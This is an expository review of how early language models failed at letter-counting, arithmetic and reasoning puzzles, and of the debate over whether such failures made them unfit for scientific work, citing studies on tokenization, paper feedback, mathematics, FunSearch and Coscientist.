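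Rewording the question was less reliable. Across six wordings of the same letter-counting question, Xu and Ma found that Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%, and GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 93.4%. They concluded that phrasing was irrelevant to the failures, because no wording helped in every case, but their figures show that it affected accuracy considerably.

These explanations are compatible, and together they account for the failures better than any one does alone. The model receives tokens, so it has to recall a word's letters instead of reading them, and its recall is uneven because training text seldom mentions them. A model that answers at once also has to recall the spelling and count in the same step. If it spells the word out first, each letter becomes a separate token in the text that the model can count, much as writing out products made multiplication easier.

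### Why spelling comes late in training

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how models' knowledge of letters develops during training. They built an artificial language whose words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, each word a single token, with vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words. They trained small transformers on 19 tasks in this language. Seven dealt with whole words, such as removing one from a sentence, and 12 with letters, such as deleting every r or writing words backwards. No task involved counting, so the test was limited to whether the model could connect tokens with their letters.

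The models' accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. With 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) had still not shown this rise after 750,000 training steps, while one with 150 million parameters showed it after 81,000. With an extra component that supplied the letters of each token, the smaller model needed only 77,000 steps.

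Cosma and colleagues' explanation is that people almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. They compare this with common sense, which people also rarely write down because everyone has it. A commenter on Language Log had made the same guess about spelling in 2024, noting that nobody who has just typed "strawberry" needs to ask about its r's.

The model lacks the link between a token's number and its spelling, and the text gives it few chances to learn that link. This idea has been stated formally as the claim that a word's context carries almost no information about its letters. Taken literally, that claim is wrong, because context carries a lot of information about which word comes next, and the word determines its letters.

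To explain the suddenness, they borrow a model from Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. Imagine the tokens and the letters as two sets of points, with a line for every connection that the network has learned. At first the lines form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number, most of the clusters join up within a short time, and the network can then generalise. On this account, the training time before the jump should grow in proportion to

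√(|V| × k)

where |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary and *k* the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should lengthen the wait by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In a model with 45 million parameters, going from 8,192 to 16,384 words lengthened it from 180,000 steps to 260,000, a factor of 1.44.

The agreement is good, but the models were tiny compared with commercial chatbots, and the words were meaningless and equally frequent. On real sentences from Wikipedia, the ordinary small model never learned the letter tasks. GPT-4 and its rivals had learned to spell, as the test by McCoy and colleagues showed. The experiment therefore helps to explain why spelling is slow to learn, but not why a model that can spell a word doesn't spell it out before counting its letters.

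### Is it like an optical illusion?

Some defenders of language models compare the strawberry question to an optical illusion in which two squares of the same grey look different because of the shades around them. Nobody concludes from the illusion that the viewer is unintelligent, because the mistake comes from how human vision works.

The comparison is right that much of the trouble comes from the form in which the model receives the question. GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly when it showed its working, so a wrong count is poor evidence that a model can't count. Under the second premise of the argument about science, a wrong count would imply that inability. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a closer parallel, a person who hears the word "strawberry". The listener can't see the letters either, but can spell the word and count them. When the same commenter told GPT-3.5 to write one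 letter per line and keep a running total, it correctly reached three.

But people who know about an illusion can allow for it, by saying that they may be seeing it wrong or by covering the surrounding shades and looking again. The chatbots of 2024 answered "two" without warning that they had not received the letters. They could have spelled the word out first, but usually didn't. As another LessWrong commenter put it, the model "doesn't expect the task to be tricky or hard", so the user has to know about the problem and ask for the spelling.

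Chatbots sometimes repeated the mistake even when the letters were in view. In an exchange that Language Log reproduced from *Inc.* magazine, the user spelled out the word in groups of letters and counted three r's. ChatGPT called this a clever trick and replied that there were "still just two". The writer John Scalzi reported that a chatbot accepted his correction and then gave the wrong number again in the same conversation, although a reader who tried this with Google's Gemini found that it kept to the corrected answer. These are single conversations, but the input format doesn't fully explain the error in the *Inc.* exchange.

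For someone using a model in research, getting no warning of a miscount is a bigger problem than the miscount itself. The chatbots gave wrong counts as confidently as right ones, and people cannot tell which answers need checking by how easy the questions seem to them.

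## Who argued from simple failures to poor scientific use, and how?

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* is the fullest case that a language model's simple mistakes make it unfit for serious scientific work. Arkoudas posted the first version on 21 July 2023 and a revised one on 10 August. In January 2023, he had called ChatGPT a seminal breakthrough and argued that such systems build real abstractions, but found their reasoning severely limited. GPT-4 also impressed him, and he set out to test whether it still had this weakness.

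He used "reasoning" to mean mainly deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He tested GPT-4 on 21 short problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic, scheduling and directions on a map. He made up most of them and altered the rest so that the model would be less likely to have memorised the answers. He also questioned it about its explanations. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems.

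In one problem, GPT-4 had to determine whether a stack of five blocks must contain a green block directly on top of a non-green one, given that the second block from the top is green and the fourth is not. It must, because the third block either is green and sits on the non-green fourth, or is not green and has the green second block on top of it. GPT-4 answered that the information was insufficient. As a counterexample, it offered a stack in which every block except the fourth was green, but in that stack the green third block sits on the non-green fourth. Another problem gave a patient's heart rate at 9 a.m., her blood pressure at 7 p.m. and her time of death, 11 p.m. GPT-4 could not say definitively whether she had been alive at noon.

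Two of the 21 problems tested arithmetic and counting. Arkoudas called basic arithmetic "a necessary ingredient for reasoning", and his example was a wrong product of 1405 and 1421. He also thought any generally capable reasoning system must be able to count. When a formula had 27 negation signs in front of it, GPT-4 counted 28. That mistake is serious in logic because an odd number of negations reverses a formula's meaning, while an even number leaves it unchanged.

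According to Arkoudas, people who say that GPT-4 can reason might mean that it reasons as well as an average person, or that it reasons well enough to serve as an off-the-shelf component in science, medicine and engineering. He held that his results refuted both claims. He concluded that using such models in software development, science or engineering for anything beyond tedious tasks was "fraught with serious risks".

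Arkoudas still thought the models could be very effective for programming questions that people discuss widely online, such as how to unzip a file in Python, so his verdict was narrower than "useless". He expected the models' reasoning to improve, and he thought software that checks proofs would become more important if it did. He suggested that developers could require models to write their reasoning in a notation that such software can read.

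Arkoudas's evidence consists of individual conversations. He warned that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run, but said that the errors tended to recur. On the forum Hacker News, the user owenversteeg tried five of the problems and reported that GPT-4 solved them all, then found another that it got wrong. Other users argued about which version of the model Arkoudas had tested. Both the paper and the thread are anecdotal, so GPT-4's success rate on these problems remains unknown.

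### From one product to the integrity of science

Arkoudas's arithmetic example reached a wider scientific audience through a paper in *PNAS*, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, by Binz, Alaniz and colleagues. The paper brought together four groups of scientists with different views. Its introduction quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's forecast that AI of 2026, combined with tools such as proof checkers, would be a trustworthy co-author. It then lists the failure to multiply two four-digit numbers among the flaws that "could endanger the integrity of science if we act carelessly".

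The introduction cites only Arkoudas's paper for the models' failures at multiplication, and that paper's section on arithmetic contains one example. Dziri and colleagues had better evidence, from hundreds of questions. The introduction also limits its claim to failures "when directly asked for the answer as opposed to writing code". This matters because a researcher who needs a product can ask for code, and the introduction itself mentions models that solve university mathematics problems by writing programs to calculate the answers.

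*PNAS* received the article in February 2024, accepted it on 21 October and published it on 27 January 2025. The article describes the failures as those of the most capable models "at present", but OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 before *PNAS* accepted it. A reader in 2025 could easily have mistaken a finding about GPT-4 for one about current models.

Earlier public examples mostly involved failures of other kinds. For the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023), in *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, described a test of whether ChatGPT knew the basics of rocketry. The staff asked it for the rocket equation, which gives the change in speed that a rocket can achieve:

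Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass before it burns its fuel, and m₁ is its mass afterwards. Tiera Fletcher, a rocket scientist, found that ChatGPT's version was missing too many variables. Paulo Lozano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at about half a dozen results and called them "a fail". OpenAI announced an update that week, and a quick retry suggested some improvement, but important equations still contained errors.

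This was mainly a failure to recall a textbook formula. ChatGPT also gave several versions of the equation, some better than others, so a single answer would not have shown how often it was wrong. The article counted faulty engine drawings by image generators as further failures, but these are not evidence about ChatGPT because other programs made them.

Galactica, a language model for science from Facebook's parent company Meta, had failed in public a few months before. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that Meta trained it on material including 48 million scientific papers, and promoted it as able to summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems and write scientific code. Meta also advertised that it could "reason about scientific knowledge", according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Meta withdrew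 the public demo on 17 November 2022, after three days. Binz and colleagues report that critics had found it inventing papers, sometimes attributing them to real authors, and writing encyclopedia articles about the history of bears in space.

Galactica gave scientists a good reason not to trust unchecked output, but three days of public testing could not show whether it would have helped a careful researcher. The commentary *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* supported the technical work but would have preferred that Meta assess the risks more thoroughly before releasing the demo.

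Soon after ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of language models, reported in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM that it could not reliably count to four or do one-digit arithmetic in a word problem. They considered such mistakes inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another, but they did not conclude in that article that ChatGPT would be useless to scientists. They set up a public collection of its errors so that readers could judge how far to trust it for a given purpose.

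Marcus and Davis also warned that "no single example can suffice", because the answer to the same question can change from one run to the next and can depend on details that should not matter. They cited research in which models calculated more accurately with a common number such as 24 than with a rarer one such as 23. Their collection included only errors, so it could show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

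### Four arguments

These writers used four arguments, often several at once. The arguments differ in how much they depend on the failed task being simple.

| Argument | What the simple failure contributes |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic is part of all reasoning, so a model that cannot do it cannot reason | The whole argument depends on it |
| A person who made such mistakes could not reason, so the model cannot either | The whole argument depends on it |
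| Science needs correct answers, and the models are wrong too often | It is one example, and errors on hard tasks would do as well |
| The design of language models keeps them from being reliable | It is a symptom, and the argument needs a theory of the cause |

### The missing ingredient

Arkoudas regarded calculation as a form of deduction, because each step follows from definitions, so on his view a wrong product is a failed deduction. But one failed deduction shows that GPT-4 lacked the ability only if it would also fail under other conditions. Writing long numbers with commas had removed most of its errors in adding them, and giving it examples with full working had improved its multiplication. GPT-4 therefore had some ability to calculate, though that ability was unreliable and depended on the format of the question.

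Some reasoning also probably doesn't need arithmetic. The puzzle about the green blocks involves no calculation, and people who can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads can follow the solution. GPT-4's failure on that puzzle is better evidence for Arkoudas's thesis than its multiplication error, and would be equally strong evidence if GPT-4 had multiplied perfectly.

Even if the model lacks an ability that science needs, someone else in the laboratory may have it. In Nautilus, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz described tests by Matt Hodgson, a theoretical physicist at the University of York. GPT-4 set out valid steps for solving a differential equation but got the numerical answer wrong. Hodgson considered it unreliable at solving specific advanced problems. He still used ChatGPT to write code and shorten scientific texts, and he advised users to check its output.

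### Mistakes that no person would make

Arkoudas justified judging GPT-4 as he would a person by distinguishing careless slips from a lack of competence. A tired mathematician may drop a minus sign but will correct it as soon as someone points it out, whereas someone who keeps making the same mistake under questioning has not grasped the concept.

GPT-4 kept making mistakes under questioning. Arkoudas gave it a list of 11 even numbers and asked how many selections from the list add up to 37. The answer is none, because even numbers never add up to an odd number. GPT-4 answered four, and its selections included numbers that were not on the list. After Arkoudas objected, it agreed that 1 was not on the list but then gave four new selections that all contained 1.

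Such behaviour in a person would justify a harsh verdict, because we know roughly how human abilities go together. Almost anyone who can write a sound proof can also tell whether a number appears in a short list. Only testing can show whether a language model's abilities go together in the same way, and Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, found that GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses did not match those of a student.

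Arkoudas suspected that the good results came from memorised material, which is reasonable for exam questions that have been online for years. But a critic who applies this suspicion to every success will count the model's wrong answers against it and ignore its right ones. Testing with new problems avoids this bias only if the tester decides beforehand what counts as success and reports all the results.

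The other contributors to the *PNAS* article disagreed about whether to compare language models to people. Eric Schulz and his co-authors likened the models to research assistants, who also make mistakes, and wanted scientists to embrace the models. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West objected that language models are tools, which can't learn from their mistakes or take responsibility for them as people can. If the errors of language models really are so unlike human errors, a wrong sum doesn't support the same conclusion about a model as it would about a person.

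### Wrong too often

Arkoudas expected critics to accuse him of picking bad examples. He replied that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car doesn't need to care how well the other three are inflated, and that nobody wants a bridge that is 90% likely to stand. He thought science, medicine and engineering need systems that are right every time.

Critics can argue that language models are poorly suited to science without citing simple failures. An invented reference in a literature review can do more damage than a miscounted letter, because readers are less likely to notice it. Galactica's false papers and ChatGPT's rocket equation are evidence of the same kind. So is a warning from Marco Marelli and his co-authors in the article by Binz and colleagues. They wrote that language models often do badly at logic, so using them for analysis "may lead to false conclusions".

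One of Arkoudas's problems concerned relations, which can be defined in mathematics as sets of pairs. A relation's domain is the set of all the first members of its pairs. He asked GPT-4 to prove or disprove that the domain of what two relations have in common is the same as what their domains have in common. This is false. If one relation contains only (1, 2) and the other only (1, 3), both domains contain 1, but the relations have no pair in common. GPT-4 produced a tidy proof that the claim was true, but halfway through it assumed without justification that the second members of the pairs were equal. Arkoudas noted that readers with little experience of checking proofs could easily miss this error. When he pointed it out, GPT-4 withdrew the proof.

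Errors like this were a good reason for caution in 2023, but how much they reduce a model's usefulness depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, and that getting and checking one answer takes time *t*. If the check never fails and the attempts are independent, the average time needed to get a correct answer is

t / p

If a model is right only one time in ten and each answer takes two minutes to check, finding a correct one takes 20 minutes on average. That saves a researcher most of the time if the work would otherwise take a day. The advantage disappears if checking takes as long as the work itself. Real cases are less favourable than this calculation, because a model may repeat the same mistake and people overlook errors.

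The comparison with a bridge therefore applies better to a model that works unattended as part of a larger system than to an assistant whose suggestions an engineer tests before building anything. The proof checking that Arkoudas recommended makes such an assistant much safer to use. If a program rejects every invalid proof, a researcher can use an unreliable source of proofs, although someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the researcher intended.

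### Limits of the design

Some critics argued that more data or training would not be enough. In Brumfiel's report, Bender said ChatGPT was "not actually designed to get things right" and doubted that it could ever be free of errors. Marcus said, "We need an entirely different architecture that reasons over facts". He added that this component had to be part of the system but not necessarily all of it.

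Song and Wang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT replace scientists?*, made this kind of argument without citing arithmetic errors. The two space physicists described ChatGPT as reasoning by induction, from correlations between words. They argued that scientists also need deduction, the ability to eliminate rival ideas, and occasional leaps such as Newton's connection between falling objects and the motion of the planets. They concluded that a purely inductive system, however sophisticated, would never surpass a good college student. Yet they expected ChatGPT to "definitely become a useful tool for scientific research", which is a much lower standard than replacing scientists.

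Song and Wang were partly mistaken about how ChatGPT worked. They treated it as a refined search engine that compares a question with documents on the internet, but in its basic form it answered from what its network had learned in training, without looking anything up.

We can't tell what a network learns just from knowing that it was trained to predict text. To predict what follows "1405 × 1421 =" in a correct text, a network has to work out the product or have memorised it. In the study by Bai and colleagues, some networks succeeded at multiplication while others of identical design failed, so a wrong product alone cannot prove that the design is at fault.

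Failures are better evidence of a limit in the design if they persist as models grow and training improves, so each new generation of models tests the argument. In 2025, Marcus applied it to reasoning models in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, citing their failures on the Tower of Hanoi. That same year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with a voting system. Their result is evidence against a limit on what such models can do as part of a system, but it doesn't settle what a single model can do on its own.

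### Why not use a calculator?

Arkoudas addressed the objection that a model that fails at multiplication could simply use a calculator. Some developers had proposed using the language model as a planner that breaks a problem into parts and sends each part to a suitable program. He called this circular, because deciding how to divide the problem, which programs to call and how to combine the results is planning, which requires the reasoning that GPT-4 lacked. He added that planning is extremely hard for computers even in simplified forms. *LLMs can't reason?*, a Language Log post of August 2023, singled out a related passage, on handing reasoning problems to outside systems, as especially important.

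The reply does not hold for arithmetic, because a model only has to recognise a multiplication and copy two numbers to send 1405 × 1421 to a calculator. Arkoudas himself granted that outside programs might work for simple problems that need a single call, although he thought even choosing the program and translating the question would be far from straightforward.

Arkoudas's argument is also circular if the multiplication error is meant to show that GPT-4 cannot reason, because he relies on that same inability to dismiss the calculator that would have corrected the error. He has to establish the inability with other problems, such as the one about the blocks, and the arithmetic then adds little.

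The mathematical results on planning do not support the argument either, since they concern the hardest cases a planner might face. Earlier in the same paper, Arkoudas accepted that many problems that are very hard in general are manageable in practice, because real cases have a structure that clever methods can use.

Arkoudas's own question about the even numbers is a counterexample. GPT-4 began its answer by writing a short Python program to go through every possible selection and count those that add up to 37. The program was correct and would have printed 0, but GPT-4 did not run it. It predicted the output instead and wrote 4. GPT-4 had already done the planning and lacked only a tool to run the program. OpenAI had announced such a tool, called Code Interpreter, on 6 July 2023, 15 days before Arkoudas posted the first version of his paper.

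Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 that summer with Code Interpreter and with a plug-in for Wolfram Alpha, a service that does mathematical calculations and stores scientific data. They wrote 105 new problems in science and mathematics for the tests. Davis, a critic, had earlier collected ChatGPT's errors with Marcus, and Aaronson, a computer scientist, was on leave at OpenAI.

| Type of problem | Number | Score with Wolfram Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter |
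|---|---|---|---|
| Laborious calculations, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Questions that need no calculation, such as what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Calculations of more general interest, mostly in physics and mathematics | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would have scored about 22.6 on the questions without calculation. Davis and Aaronson had chosen the problems to suit their own tastes, and warned that the scores therefore mean little in themselves. They were confident that either tool made GPT-4 significantly stronger, though they had run few tests without the tools.

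GPT-4 with Code Interpreter failed 22 times on the laborious calculations, and Davis and Aaronson marked only one of these failures as a possible miscalculation. In most of the others, GPT-4 had used a wrong formula, set up the problem incorrectly or misinterpreted the question. GPT-4 also used its tools badly. It made 40 unsuccessful requests to Wolfram Alpha for the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without help. On a compound interest problem, it did the calculation itself instead of using Code Interpreter, and got it wrong.

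Arkoudas was therefore right that a tool does not supply the judgement to use it well. Others agreed that using tools well was difficult. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists an October 2023 article by him and Marcus titled "Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think". But a circular arrangement could not have worked at all, and this one sometimes did. With either tool, GPT-4 correctly found the probability that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is about 0.289. Davis and Aaronson thought that such systems would probably be most useful when a person asked several questions and checked whether the outputs looked reasonable.

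### Objections that do not depend on wrong answers

Bender, Bergstrom and West objected to many scientific uses of language models for reasons that would apply even if the models did arithmetic perfectly. "Science is a social process," they wrote in the article by Binz and colleagues. Scientists write papers to one another to reach a shared understanding of the world, so one more paper a day is not progress in the way that one more car a day is for a car factory. Scientists also have to answer for what they write, which a language model cannot do.

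They therefore argued that using a model in place of human subjects amounts to fabricating data, and that using one to write a first draft violates the rules against plagiarism, because nobody can trace where its sentences come from. They also feared that dishonest authors would flood journals with papers that cost almost nothing to produce.

This argument concerns the roles that a model should have in science and has little bearing on whether a model can help researchers find correct results. Astronomers depend on telescopes, which take no part in scientific conversation either. Bender, Bergstrom and West accepted that language models might be adequate for checking grammar, transcribing speech and translating, and they counted writing code as a kind of translation. That is a large concession, because much of science depends on code, and a model can also use code to get a long multiplication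 right.

In the same article, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman thought AI might eventually do some scientific work better than people, but argued that people should still choose which problems to study and that human understanding should remain the goal.

Bender, Bergstrom and West also had testable doubts about usefulness. They preferred specialised tools, and they thought that scientists would underestimate the time needed to check a model's output. They noted that no published study had yet measured how much effort this checking takes, or how accurately researchers do it under pressure.

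## How useful were the models of 2023 to scientists?

Nature (2023) surveyed postdoctoral researchers around the world in June and July 2023, and 31% of employed respondents reported using chatbots. Only 17% of these users used one every day, or about one postdoc in 20. Two-thirds of respondents did not feel that AI had changed their daily work or their career plans.

Expectations were higher. In another Nature survey, published that September, more than half of some 1,600 researchers thought AI tools would become "very important" or "essential" to their fields within a decade, according to Library Learning Space (2023). Many also had strong concerns about AI's effects on research. In a later survey by the publisher Elsevier, 41% of respondents felt positive about the development of AI tools, 48% had mixed feelings and 1% felt negative, according to Times Higher Education's *One in three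 researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024). One of the most common complaints from sceptics was that the output was not good enough for specialised research, according to Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of generative AI by academic biomedical researchers*.

Surveys like these measure opinion, and researchers can like a tool even if it wastes their time, so several groups tested what the models could do.

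### Comments on a draft

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's criticisms of scientific papers with those of the papers' human reviewers. A program extracted the text of each paper and passed it to GPT-4, which listed reasons to accept the paper, reasons to reject it and possible improvements. The study covered 3,096 papers from *Nature* and 14 related journals, and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

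On the papers from the *Nature* group, 30.85% of GPT-4's points matched a point made by an individual human reviewer. The overlap between two human reviewers was slightly lower, at 28.58%. At ICLR, the overlap was 39.23% for GPT-4 and 35.25% between human reviewers. GPT-4's comments were also specific to each paper. When the researchers compared its comments on one paper with human reviews of another from the same journal and broad field, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%.

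Matching human reviewers is a modest standard, because they rarely agree with one another. GPT-4 also missed most of the points they raised. Even when three or more reviewers of a paper in the *Nature* group made the same point, GPT-4 made it only 31.67% of the time. It commented on novelty about a tenth as often as human reviewers did.

More direct evidence comes from 308 researchers at 110 American institutions, who submitted their own papers and rated GPT-4's comments on them. Of these researchers, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers, although half of the latter group still ranked them below the comments of many reviewers. The main complaint was vagueness, and one participant said the comments lacked in-depth criticism of the design of the model in their paper.

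These ratings are probably higher than scientists in general would have given, because the participants had volunteered and worked in AI or computational biology, where people tend to be familiar with such tools. On the other hand, GPT-4 was handicapped because it could not see figures and received only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, roughly half the average length in the *Nature* group. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the papers improved, and they left it to later work to test whether GPT-4 would catch a mistake in an equation or a data analysis.

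Even an unreliable assistant can be useful for reviewing a draft. One participant reported that the review took five minutes, and an author who knows the paper can dismiss a bad suggestion almost at once.

### Recalling, advising and predicting

Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four jobs in psychology, their own field. These are the main results for three of them:

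| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references presented as real | 36.0% | 5.4% |
| References with a smaller error, such as a wrong year | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Score for noticing blatant flaws in a study, out of 10 | 5.39 | 8.86 |
| Score for noticing subtle flaws, out of 10 | 4.05 | 7.26 |
| Correlation of predictions with countries' stated attitudes to sexuality | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| The same for automatic attitudes to sexuality | −0.01 | 0.15 |
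| The same for stated attitudes to age | −0.01 | −0.40 |

To test the models' references, the researchers asked each model for 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics. GPT-4 invented far fewer references than its predecessor, but only about half of the ones it gave were both real and relevant. A psychologist who asked for 20 articles could expect about ten usable ones, and would have to look up all 20 to find them.

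GPT-4 did better as an adviser on research methods. The researchers described six fictional studies with bad statistical practices and asked it for feedback. In one, the scientists had stopped collecting data as soon as their result became statistically significant, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a finding. GPT-4 noticed most of the problems even in the subtle versions, where a reader had to infer the bad practice from details such as an odd difference in sample sizes.

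For the third job, the models estimated how strongly people associate pairs of words. Both models reproduced the direction of four known gender stereotypes, such as linking women with home and men with work. These patterns are common in the text the models learned from.

The last job was the closest to producing new knowledge. The models predicted how attitudes differ across 34 countries, and the researchers checked the predictions against data from 2.3 million people that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 did well on what people say about sexuality but failed on automatic attitudes, which psychologists measure through reaction times. Its predictions for the two were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on attitudes to age.

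Many psychologists might have failed this test too. But the pattern resembles what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, where GPT-4 did best when the answer was something people often write. None of the four jobs required multiplication, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures.

### A search engine for mathematicians

Weak arithmetic might have mattered most in mathematics. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023), experts rated 1,636 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3.5 as a pass. The questions included textbook exercises, olympiad problems, integrals, proofs with missing steps and requests for definitions.

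Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 averaged 3.20 and 3.29. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a smaller selection of 170 questions. It passed every group of questions except the olympiad problems and one chapter of a graduate textbook on functional analysis.

ChatGPT was most useful for looking things up. It could often name a mathematical object from a description of its properties, which helps a mathematician who half remembers a concept and doesn't know what to search for. It was much worse at proofs. One exercise asked for a proof that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is the set A + B of all sums of their members. (A set in the plane is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges.) ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and gave as a counterexample two line segments whose sum is a filled square. It worked out the sum correctly but wrongly said that the square was not compact.

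The models almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong. Frieder and colleagues therefore recommended ChatGPT as an assistant only to people who knew enough mathematics to check its answers. They also pointed out that specialised systems did far better on individual tasks. ChatGPT averaged 2.51 on integrals from a set on which an older network trained for integration had scored nearly 100%.

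### Letting a program do the checking

In all these uses, a person had to find the model's mistakes. Two systems described in Nature in December 2023 automated some of that work by placing the model inside a larger procedure.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem. One version of the problem uses the 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of lists that contains no line. It can be posed for lists of any length, but mathematicians know the exact answer only for up to six digits.

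Finding a large collection is very hard because the number of possibilities has more than 760 digits, but a computer can check one quickly. Any two lists determine the third that would complete a line, so the computer can go through the pairs and see whether the third list is in the collection. A collection of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs.

FunSearch uses this difference between finding and checking:

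1. A person writes a program that scores a collection, and another that builds one by adding lists in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a line. The rule that sets the priorities is trivial at first.
2. The system shows the language model two earlier versions of this rule, with the better one last, and the model writes a new version.
3. The system runs the new version. It discards the rule if the program crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise scores it by the size of the collection.
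4. The system stores the rules that survive and draws mainly on the high-scoring ones for its next request.

The system keeps several separate populations of rules. Every four hours it wipes out the worse half of these populations and restarts each one with a good rule from one of the remaining populations, so that the search does not get stuck on one mediocre idea.

After about a million samples from the model, this procedure had found a collection of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. FunSearch also raised a lower bound on how fast the largest collections grow as the lists get longer, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. That was the biggest improvement in 20 years, though the new bound was still far from the upper bound of 2.756. People contributed to this improvement by reading the code of a successful rule, noticing a symmetry and restricting the next search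 to symmetric solutions.

The same method produced a practical result in packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. On the largest test, that rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a rule found by FunSearch used 0.03% more.

The FunSearch researchers chose a fast model over a better one. They described it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and said it probably made little use of information about the problem. This was enough because the automatic check could reject wrong ideas with almost no effort, so the model could be wrong most of the time. FunSearch also improves its chances as it runs by basing each request to the model on its best results so far.

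According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when a program can check solutions quickly, when the score shows small improvements, and when a person can isolate the part of the program that needs a new idea. Few scientific problems meet all three conditions. Theorem proving did not, because it was unclear how to give a failed proof a useful score.

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 planned chemistry experiments (*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023). GPT-4 could issue four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up equipment manuals and carry out an experiment. In the main test, the system had to perform two standard reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, using a pipetting robot and a plate of chemicals.

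GPT-4 looked up the reactions, chose suitable starting materials, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong command name for the robot's heater-shaker, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 consulted the manual and corrected the name, and the program ran. The chemists analysed the mixtures with a mass spectrometer, which helps identify molecules by their mass, and found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

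The web search also supplied facts that GPT-4 lacked. When the researchers asked several models how to make seven common compounds, every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with web search described the chemistry correctly, though without much detail.

Each of these checks catches only some mistakes. A robot will not run a program with an invalid command, but it will run a valid program for the wrong reaction, and only the chemical analysis can reveal that error. In another test, Coscientist needed a hint from the researchers about how colours absorb light. In a third, at a remote laboratory, the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues concluded that such laboratories needed automatic quality control. They called the system a proof of concept. Chemists already knew how to carry out both reactions, so completing them demonstrated competent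 laboratory work rather than discovery.

Other chemists were building similar systems. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 eighteen chemistry tools and used the system to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. In *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, seven GPT-4 assistants split the work of improving the synthesis of porous crystals.

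### The case for optimism

In their part of the article by Binz and colleagues, Eric Schulz and his co-authors left it to researchers to check the models' output. They reported that the quality of writing, programming and other routine work in their laboratories had risen significantly since most of their researchers began using language models, though they admitted that their experience might be biased. They also cited the ratings that Liang and colleagues collected.

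Schulz and his co-authors argued mainly that science already has rules for working with people who make mistakes. Researchers check information whatever its source, describe their methods openly and take responsibility for what they publish. The group saw no need for new rules if researchers did the same when using a language model. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes and, following their own advice, disclosed this.

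They were more worried about reproducibility. While revising one of their papers, they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the company behind the model had changed it. So they wanted scientists to use open models, which stay the same and can be run on researchers' own computers.

Comparing a model to an assistant is useful for deciding who should be responsible, but less so for deciding how much checking is necessary. A supervisor gradually learns which tasks an assistant can do alone. GPT-4's errors were harder to anticipate, since it could criticise a study design well and also invent a reference that looked real.

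Terence Tao thought that the AI of 2023 could already give a working mathematician promising leads. His forecast of a trustworthy co-author by 2026 assumed that the models would have proof checkers, internet search and software for symbolic mathematics. It also included the condition "when used properly", which appears in the fuller quotation in AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction* (2026) but not in the article by Binz and colleagues.

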